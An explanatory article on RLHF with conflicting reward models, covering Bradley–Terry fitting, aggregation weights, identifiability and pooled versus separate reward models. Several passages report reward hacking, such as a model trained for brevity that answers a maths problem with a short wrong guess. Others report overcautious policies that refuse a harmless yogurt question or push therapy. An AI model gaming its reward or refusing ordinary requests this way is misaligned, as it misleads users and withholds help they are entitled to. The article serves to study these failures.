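# When Training on Conflicting Reward Models Preserves Human Preferences

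## What reward models are and how their objectives conflict

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers fit reward models to human judgments, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

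Developers usually want several things from a model, such as being helpful, refusing dangerous requests and keeping its answers short. They may fit a separate reward model to each goal and train on some combination of the scores. Sometimes a change that raises one score lowers another. Whether the trained model still does what people prefer depends on how the developers learned the rewards, how they combined them, and how strongly they optimised the model for the combined score.

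### From comparisons to a trained policy

The policy, written $\pi$, is the model being trained. It gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that is still standard. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This produced the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from which reward training starts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team fitted the reward model to the pairwise comparisons in each ranking (36 for a ranking of nine responses). Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise its reward.

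Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(y_w \text{ is preferred to } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

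Two responses with equal rewards split people evenly. A lead of one point means that 73% prefer the higher-scoring response, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{C}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

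where $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score. Only differences between scores enter it, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand: they set the average score of the contractors' own answers to zero.

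With the reward model in place, the policy is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, and the left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this penalty to keep a language model near its starting point. Developers use it because a reward model learns from a limited range of responses and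 may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately, but they differ in how much they rely on it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic study, Bai, Jones and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, this objective would have an exact solution, which Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use in their analysis:

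$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by one point, the trained policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never produces the other response. A small error in the reward model can therefore have a large effect when $\beta$ is low. Real neural networks only approximate this solution.

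The recipe works, in that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. But Ouyang and colleagues caution that they aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

### Several rewards for one response

With $M$ objectives, every response has a vector of rewards, $\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1(x,y), \dots, r_M(x,y))$. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer must choose an aggregation rule that turns the vector into one. The commonest is a weighted sum,

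$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y), \qquad w_m \ge 0,\quad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

which then takes the place of $r_\theta$ in the objective above.

Lee and colleagues trained a single model to accept the weights as part of its prompt, which makes their effect easy to see. In one test, the user asked what animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals such as deer, ducks, elk and bear. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

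Suppose the plain list scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the list with advice scores 2 and 2, and the refusal scores 0 and 3. If harmlessness has weight $w$ and helpfulness has weight $1-w$, the totals are $3(1-w)$, $2$ and $3w$. The plain list wins when $w$ is below one third, the refusal wins when $w$ is above two thirds, and the list with advice wins in between. The winner depends on the weights because none of these responses beats another on both scores. An insulting refusal that scored 0 and 1 could not win under any positive weights, because the polite refusal is just as helpful and less harmful.

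The same idea applies to whole policies, judged by their average reward on each objective. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The average reward vectors of these policies make up the Pareto front. Any policy that maximises a weighted sum of the average rewards, with every weight positive, is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that did better on one objective and no worse on the others would have a higher sum.

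*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses "conflict" mainly for the trade-offs near this front, because several rewards can often rise together further away from it. The room for such joint gains varies with the task. Lee and colleagues measured how often a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model ranked two responses in the same order, using responses from a model not yet trained for either objective. On dialogue data, the two reward models agreed on 26% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if their scores were unrelated. In the other pairs, a gain on one score generally meant a loss on the other. For two reward models that scored summaries, agreement was 44%, close to the level expected for unrelated scores.

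### Where the conflict comes from

In the hunting prompt, qualities of a single response conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives a starker example, with two responses to a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One is more helpful because it is more complete and better organised, and the other is less harmful. The project's annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues also collected separate comparisons for each quality, and found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting judgments of the other. A model trained on a mixture of the data could learn both, but the balance was delicate. Some of their early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, which the team attributed to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

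People also disagree with one another, even about a single quality. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, give the example of readers who want a concise answer and readers who want every piece of background. They point out that the usual single reward model captures only general preferences. In this case, each entry of the reward vector can represent a person or group, and its weight sets how much their wishes count, which is harder to settle than how much brevity matters. Even InstructGPT's training labelers, who had passed a screening test and worked from shared instructions, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

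A third source of conflict is adding an auxiliary reward for a desirable side property to the primary reward for the task. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, rewarded a small model for correct answers to mathematics problems and also for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). One problem asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, which is 4. Trained on correctness alone, the model reasoned its way to 4 in 205 tokens. Trained on the sum of the two rewards, it answered "1" in eight tokens. It is hard to call this a trade-off between things people value, because people who ask for brevity don't want a short wrong answer. The same model produced a short correct answer when the researchers gave the brevity reward only for correct answers, so the conflict came largely from the rule for combining the rewards.

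Better data may help when a quality is badly measured, and a better rule for combining rewards may help with a brevity bonus, but neither will resolve a disagreement between people who want different things.

### Four meanings of preserving preferences

The developer optimises a proxy reward, which may be one reward model or a combination. It stands in for the true reward, the usually unknown function that would score behaviour exactly as the relevant people prefer. A policy $\pi$ has expected proxy reward $J(\pi)$ and expected true reward $J^*(\pi)$. Training raises $J$, but the claim that training preserves preferences is about $J^*$ and can mean at least four things.

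The most demanding requirement for a proxy reward is that it rank all policies as the true reward does. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply a similar standard to individual responses, calling a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true preference ordering. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a slightly looser condition that allows ties, and call two reward functions a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite ways. They consider every policy, even though training ends with only one, because nobody can predict the route an optimiser will take or where it will stop, so they would like every gain in proxy reward to be safe.

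Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this too restrictive to be of practical use and instead require only that the trained policy earn at least as much true reward as the reference policy, so that $J^*(\pi) \ge J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is a modest demand, since a policy that training leaves unchanged meets it. They define reward hacking as failing to meet it after optimising a proxy that correlated with the true reward on the reference policy's own behaviour. The correlation condition excludes cases such as training on the exact negative of the true reward, which would also make things worse but which nobody would call a proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

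An alternative to the floor is to require small regret, the true reward lost by using this policy instead of the best one: $\max_{\pi'} J^*(\pi') - J^*(\pi)$. Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the best possible policy has a true reward of 10. Training that raises the policy's true reward from 5 to 6 meets the floor but leaves a regret of 4, while training that lowers it from 9.5 to 9.2 breaks the floor but leaves a regret of only 0.8. If $J$ and $J^*$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, and training finds the policy with the highest $J$, then the regret is at most $2\varepsilon$, because $J$ is at most $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen policy and at most $\varepsilon$ too low for the best one. But Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain situations, so there is no useful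 $\varepsilon$ for the bound.

This all assumes that there is one true reward. When people disagree there may be none, and it is then natural to require that the outcome respect whatever agreement exists among the people consulted. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) takes its tests from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. If everyone prefers one response to another, the learned reward should rank it higher (this is also called Pareto optimality, applied to people instead of objectives). If the majority preferences on each pair of responses form a consistent ranking, the reward should reproduce that ranking. Bradley–Terry training passes the unanimity test when the reward function can take any form, but it can fail the majority test. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that it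 can fail either test when the reward must be a linear function of a response's features.

These aims require different conditions. Whether the rankings match depends on the two reward functions and the policies being compared. The floor depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and on how far training moves the policy away from that behaviour. Small regret requires the proxy to be accurate about the best policies, which may behave in ways no labeler has seen. Respect for agreement depends on how the developer pools the comparisons, before any policy exists.

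Much work on conflicting rewards proves that a method reaches the Pareto front of the reward models it was given, which is a result about the proxies rather than the human preferences they stand for. Li and colleagues point out that when the true reward is unknown, Pareto optimality among the rewards in use is not sufficient. Their example illustrates this. If a model could not give an answer that was both short and correct, an eight-token wrong guess would be Pareto-optimal, because no other answer it could give would be as short and score higher on correctness. Lee and colleagues ran into the same problem with a harmlessness reward model trained on a widely used dataset. Policies with most of their weight on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, while a second harmlessness model,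 kept out of training, scored them lower.

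## What comparisons reveal about a reward function

Take the easiest case, a single labeler with stable preferences who judges responses for one quality, say helpfulness, as many times as the developer likes. For every pair the labeler sees, the developer learns the exact probability $p$ that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

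The left-hand side is the log-odds of the choice, so each pair determines only the difference between two rewards. Adding a constant to every reward still leaves these differences unchanged. The constant, $C(x)$, can vary from prompt to prompt because labelers only compare responses to the same prompt. If an answer about tax scores 3 and a poem written for another prompt scores 1, we can't conclude that the tax answer is better. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

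Differences in reward add up. If the labeler prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each difference is one point, so A's reward is two points higher than C's. The model then predicts that the labeler would choose A over C 88% of the time, even if the labeler never compares them. Comparisons determine the differences among all the responses only if a chain of comparisons links them. If the labeler has compared D and E only with each other, the difference between D and A could be anything.

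*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers responses that are all linked by comparisons, where no choice is certain. It shows that a reward function reproducing all the choice probabilities exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The function is then unique up to an additive constant. The loop from A to B to C and back to A gives $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. If the labeler chose A over C only 73% of the time, the sum would be 1 and no reward function would fit, although the labeler would still rank the three responses consistently.

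With finite data, if A wins every recorded comparison, the fit keeps improving as A's lead in reward grows, without limit. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore states the requirement for a fixed set of items as strong connectivity, meaning that a chain of wins must lead from any item to any other.

Language-model datasets fall far short of this, since they typically contain a single comparison for each pair. The classical theory, which dates to Ford's 1957 work, suits players who meet repeatedly in a tournament. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that it doesn't carry over directly to one network that scores every prompt and response. Most of the links between responses come from the network itself, which gives similar scores to responses with similar features. A judgment about two poems can therefore inform the scores of other poems, but if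 labelers have only compared poems with poems, the scores of poems relative to anything else are guesswork.

### Why the constant is usually harmless

This kind of ambiguity does no harm if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended application (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

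Choosing among responses to one prompt passes this test. In the exact solution for the trained policy, adding $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies every response's term by the same factor, $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. A weighted sum of several rewards also passes, since the weighted constants add up to another constant for the prompt.

Other aggregation rules can fail. Suppose a developer takes the lower of two reward models' scores, and response P scores 2 and 0 while response Q scores 1 and 1. Q wins by 1 to 0. Now suppose the second model's scores were all 5 higher, which no comparison could rule out. P would score 2 and 5, Q would score 1 and 6, and P would win by 2 to 1. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues met this problem in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) when they combined reward models by minimum and median. They added a small penalty to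 the training loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Nagpal and colleagues instead subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, such as a polite refusal when scoring harmlessness.

### The unit of a reward and the hidden exchange rate

Comparisons fix the scale of a reward, but only relative to the labelers' noise. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call Bradley–Terry rewards "scale-free", but doubling every reward changes a predicted choice probability of 73% to 88%, so the data can distinguish the two scales. If a labeler perceives the true gap in value $v$ through noise of size $s$, the choice probability is $\sigma(v/s)$, a form that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives from a more general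 model. The fit can therefore recover only the ratio $v/s$, and more consistent labelers produce larger reward differences for the same gap in value.

Although this matters a great deal with two objectives, it hardly matters with one, because multiplying all the rewards by three has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by three, and developers tune $\beta$ anyway.

Suppose one response is better than another by some amount of real value, and that labelers agree on this 73% of the time when the difference is in helpfulness but 95% of the time when an equally valuable difference is in harmlessness. The learned gaps are

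$$\log\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9$$

A developer who gives each reward a weight of one half unintentionally gives harmlessness about three times as much influence as helpfulness. The policy will give up nearly three units of real helpfulness to gain one of harmlessness. If two responses are equally good overall, but one is a unit more helpful and the other a unit more harmless, the weighted sum scores the more harmless one about 0.97 higher. A policy trained with a low $\beta$ will then choose that response almost every time, if both started out equally likely. Weights of about 75% for helpfulness and 25% for harmlessness would have given the two responses equal scores. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to imply, which can't be answered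 without knowing the units.

The level of agreement among labelers is not a reliable measure of how much a difference matters, though the two may sometimes correspond. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out that nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Bradley–Terry training gives these improvements the same size. Labelers can also split almost evenly over an important difference. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the responses are close in value from pairs that are hard because the important difference is hidden, as with a fluent answer that is subtly misleading. Both produce votes near 50–50, so the fit treats both as small gaps.

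In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the true gap in reward between the two responses multiplied by the labeler's attention to that pair, plus any bias, such as a liking for a familiar format. Collecting more votes won't separate the gap from attention and bias. If attention can vary from pair to pair, then even without bias, every reward function that ranks the more popular response higher in each pair can explain the choices perfectly. If bias can vary too, any reward function can explain them.

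### Putting two rewards on one scale

Rescaling both reward models so that their scores have the same spread would not solve the problem, because the spread depends on which responses are in the data. Someone still has to make a value judgment about how much a point from one model is worth relative to a point from the other.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always find the most preferred of the models it could produce, because training makes trade-offs between prompts. In one run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, the loss was higher at the end than at the start on 27 of 100 held-out examples. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. If these judgments cover every prompt and pair of responses, fitting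 the reward to the stated amounts and maximising its average does find the most preferred model, assuming that the amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same.

Labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that naming a dollar amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices. This is good evidence that choices leave out something labelers can express, though the payments were hypothetical. The amounts were for overall quality, but asking for separate amounts for helpfulness and harmlessness would give both rewards in dollars. However, the method divides each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, and doing this separately for each objective would again erase the exchange rate between them.

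Alternatively, a developer can show labelers two responses, one more helpful and the other more harmless, and ask which is better overall. If labelers split evenly when one response scores 1.0 higher on the helpfulness model and the other scores 2.9 higher on the harmlessness model, those two gaps are worth the same, which gives the 75–25 weights. With many such pairs, the developer can estimate the weights by finding the ones that best predict the overall choices from the two score gaps. This works only if labelers notice both differences, since an even split caused by inattention looks the same in the data as a real tie.

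### When people don't choose as the model assumes

When no reward function reproduces the choices, training still returns one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that it is the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. This reward function can still get the ranking wrong. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B and B is better than C, but the labeler sees the difference between B and C much more clearly than the other differences. The labeler picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority choice is correct for every pair, yet the fitted reward puts B first, because B's large win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A.

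The labeler may also be judging something other than the sum of rewards. This matters mostly for systems that act over many steps, where people compare short stretches of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a car speeding towards a wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total so far, as nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, here the value lost through poor decisions during the stretch $\zeta$:

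$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected total reward achievable from state $s_t$ onwards, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the highest achievable from that state if the first action is $a_t$.

Given unlimited comparisons of every pair of stretches of behavior, choices made by regret provably identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while choices made by total reward may not. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky action has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A labeler who always picks the higher total ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these rankings don't show whether to take the gamble. A labeler who judges by regret compares the decisions, and so prefers the risky action when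 the prize is 11 even if it happened to lose. If the labeler who judges by totals sometimes made mistakes, that would help identify the reward function, because the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gaps between totals.

Adding a constant to the reward can also be harmful when a task ends once the agent reaches a goal. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent learns to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the agent learns never to reach it. If people judge by total reward, this change doesn't affect their choices between segments of equal length.

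In a delivery game on a grid, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and that learning with the regret model produced better policies. The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less plausible when they know little about the task. The two models give identical predictions for single complete responses to the same prompt, so the distinction doesn't affect ordinary chatbot training. It would affect an agent trained on two objectives if people judged single steps by regret and the developer fitted their judgments as if they were based on reward. Each learned score would then measure a decision against the best policy for that objective alone, and adding the scores would not in general measure decisions against the best policy for both together.

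### Preferences that no reward function can express

Even a perfectly attentive person can have preferences that no reward function represents. A developer might want an assistant to be as harmless as possible and to use helpfulness only to break ties. No weighted sum of the two does this, because a gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small enough increase in the chance of harm, however heavily the sum weights harmlessness.

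Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, show that such a goal can still have an optimal policy. They consider preferences between probability distributions over whole histories, with finitely many actions, observations and steps. By a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a reward function expresses the preferences exactly when four conditions hold:

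- Any two distributions can be compared (totality).
- If B is at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A (transitivity).
- Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third distribution never changes which is better, or whether they are tied (convexity).
- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (interpolation).

The tie-breaking rule violates only interpolation. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists whenever preferences satisfy totality, transitivity and consistency, a weaker form of convexity. Consistency requires only that mixing never reverses a weak preference, so mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie. This allows for a person who rejects any chance of some disaster and stops caring about the difference between two options once both carry the same chance of it.

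Totality and transitivity alone are not enough. In one counterexample, the best plan at the start is to avoid a certain action everywhere, but after one opening the preferences reverse and the action becomes desirable, so no policy is best both at the start and after that opening.

### Which conditions can be tested

For weights on learned rewards to mean what a developer intends, the following have to hold, roughly in this order:

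1. Preferences over policies are total, transitive and consistent, so that a best policy exists. Testing this fully would require questions about gambles between outcomes, which ordinary comparisons of two responses don't include.
2. The preferences also satisfy convexity and interpolation, so that a reward function can express them. This needs the same kind of question.
3. People choose according to that reward in the way the model assumes. Developers can check whether total reward or regret better predicts new choices, and can test for loops whose log-odds don't sum to zero. Xing ran the loop test on 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise ($p = 0.008$). The misfit was real but small, and pooling different voters and prompts could have caused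 it. The test needs repeated comparisons of the same items, which most training datasets lack.
4. Attention is equal across pairs and bias is absent. The loop test catches some failures, but a steady liking for concise answers would pass it. Choices alone can't settle the matter, though response times or eye movements may help.
5. Comparisons link the responses that matter. Pukdee and colleagues measure this by asking how far two reward functions can differ on the responses of interest while nearly agreeing on the pairs in the data. They trained reward models on four datasets and tested them all on general instructions from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two datasets focused on safety had weak links to the test and reached 74–75% accuracy. A third, SHP, had the strongest links and reached 78%, despite smaller gaps between its learned rewards. UltraFeedback's own training data reached 82%,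 with weaker links than SHP but larger gaps.
6. The rewards share a unit of value. No amount of data collected separately for each objective can test this. It takes judgments on a common scale, or comparisons that set one objective against another.

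## Training one reward model or several

Suppose a developer has one set of comparisons in which labelers picked the more helpful response and another in which they picked the less harmful one. The developer can train a single reward model on both sets, train a separate model on each, or train one network with separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness.

A pooled model gives each response a single score. If the labelers had judged which response was better overall, that score would reflect how they traded helpfulness against harm. But when each judgment covers only one quality, no comparison contains a trade-off, and the balance depends on incidental factors such as how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected. A single score also doesn't show why a response received it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if most of the preferred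 responses in the data are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even on prompts where they don't matter.

Separate reward models keep a ranking for each quality, and the developer can later change how much each quality counts without retraining them. But they take more computation, their scores have no common unit, and each is trained on only one kind of prompt. A helpfulness model trained only on ordinary requests may be unreliable on dangerous ones.

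A reward model with several outputs uses one shared network to turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. A small output layer for each quality, called a head, then computes a score from these features. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) averages five such scores, so the developer can see exactly how much each quality contributed to the reward. An earlier model, ArmoRM, has 19 outputs and another network that weights them according to the prompt. This design gives each quality its own score but depends on the same features being suitable for all of them.

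### Early experience with helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues pooled both kinds of comparison to train each reward model. Larger reward models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more accurate on both kinds and much less sensitive to the proportions in the mixture.

The two halves of their dataset, now known as HH-RLHF, differ in how the conversations were collected as well as in the quality judged. For helpfulness, workers asked for assistance and picked the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so the conversations tended to get worse as they went on. The team thought this method was good for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

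Meta instead trained two reward models for *Llama 2* (2023), one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model was also trained on some safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) still treated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but an AI system judged harmlessness instead of people. For later datasets such as HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response on several attributes, which made reward models with many outputs practical.

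### What small mixed models lose

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared pooled and single-objective models. They trained three sizes each of SmolLM2 and GPT-2, two families of small language models, on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the harmless half, or both. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 54 reward models. They tested the models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks, in which the model has to give the best response the highest score.

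To measure what mixing preserves, they define

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

where $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right. A retention of 1 means that the mixed model gets everything right that either of the others did. The average was 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on the harmlessness tasks. It reached 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions and 0.87 on refusing offensive requests, but fell to 0.33 on a set of questions that a model should decline to answer, and to 0.24 on a set of adversarial comparisons, where a superficially appealing response competes with a better one.

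These retention figures need careful interpretation because they are close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy, which averaged 50% on the helpfulness tasks and 61% on the harmlessness tasks. When there are two responses and the single-objective models disagree, one of the models must be right. They disagree often, so $C_H \cup C_S$ covers most of the test.

The mixed model's low retention on adversarial comparisons may not reflect a lost skill. In the set with a retention of 0.24, the harmless model was right 74% of the time, the helpful model 23% and the mixed model 21%. Tanwar and Atanasova take the harmless model's higher score as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading responses. But the harmless model was right only 16–18% of the time on two sets of ordinary instructions, where guessing would give 50%. A model would produce both results if it simply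 tended to prefer the response that looked less helpful.

The single-objective models also look better than they are when each task has only one kind of correct answer. XSTest, one of the safety tests, contains prompts that a model should refuse and harmless prompts that merely sound alarming:

| Reward model | Correct when it should favour refusing | Correct when it should favour answering |
|---|---|---|
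| Harmless only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpful only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Mixed | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The mixed model scores lower than the relevant specialist in each column, but it is the only one of the three that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. It averages 75% across both columns, while the others average just over 50%.

The mixed model also had drawbacks. On dangerous requests that a model should refuse, the harmless model scored the refusal higher 96% of the time, while the mixed model did so only 42% of the time. Even when the mixed model ranked the responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero than the single-objective models' scores. A lower KL penalty could make up for the smaller gaps between scores, but it would also amplify the reward model's mistakes.

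### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for a cause inside the networks. For each single-objective model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the harmless model's accuracy by 12 points on harmlessness tasks and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. It lowered the helpful model's accuracy by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. However, damage alone could explain part of this, because a model that is right 6% of the time on a two-way choice will tend to move towards 50% if its scores become less decisive.

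The evidence from the mixed model is more direct. About half of the neurons picked out in at least one single-objective model were picked out in both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. Zeroing these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons unique to either objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared set is about twice as large as each unique set, but that difference seems too small to explain the larger drop.

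Shared neurons could represent something useful for both objectives, such as whether a response is on topic. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed one, a technique called activation patching. They scored a task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen ones, which is good evidence that the two objectives use the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which is very little evidence of this.

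### Whether the cost persists in larger models

The largest model in this study had 1.7 billion parameters, and there are signs that the problem shrinks as models get larger. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons was about six points below the average of the two single-objective models at 135 million parameters, four points below at 360 million and one point below at 1.7 billion. Average retention on the harmlessness tasks rose from 0.53 at the smallest size to 0.73 at the largest. The GPT-2 models didn't show this trend, although results for the largest one varied a lot between seeds.

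The SmolLM2 trend fits what Bai and colleagues found with models up to 30 times larger. A large network may have enough capacity to represent both objectives without much interference, but neither study shows this. Bai and colleagues measured accuracy, not what happens inside the network. I would therefore read the neuron results as an account of how pooling can fail when a model has too little capacity, and be wary of applying them to reward models in general.

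HH-RLHF is also unusual in that you can nearly always tell from the prompt which quality the labeler was judging, so some of the harm from mixing may come from the data rather than from the objectives. The finding still matters in practice because the dataset remains popular, with over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026.

### When the prompt reveals the objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal inference problem. To predict how someone judging helpfulness would rate responses to a dangerous request, a model needs examples of such judgments, or at least of judgments on responses with similar features. This condition, which they call overlap, requires every relevant combination of features to have some chance of appearing under each objective.

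They tested it on a version of HH-RLHF with added synthetic labels for harmlessness on the helpful half and for helpfulness on the harmless half. This let them vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt. They compared a single-output model that received the objective as input, a two-headed model, and a two-headed model with a penalty that discouraged the shared features from revealing the objective. When the objective always matched the prompt, as in the original dataset, all three scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, barely better than guessing. All three improved when the training data included some mismatched examples. The two-headed model then did better than the single-output model, and the penalty helped further.

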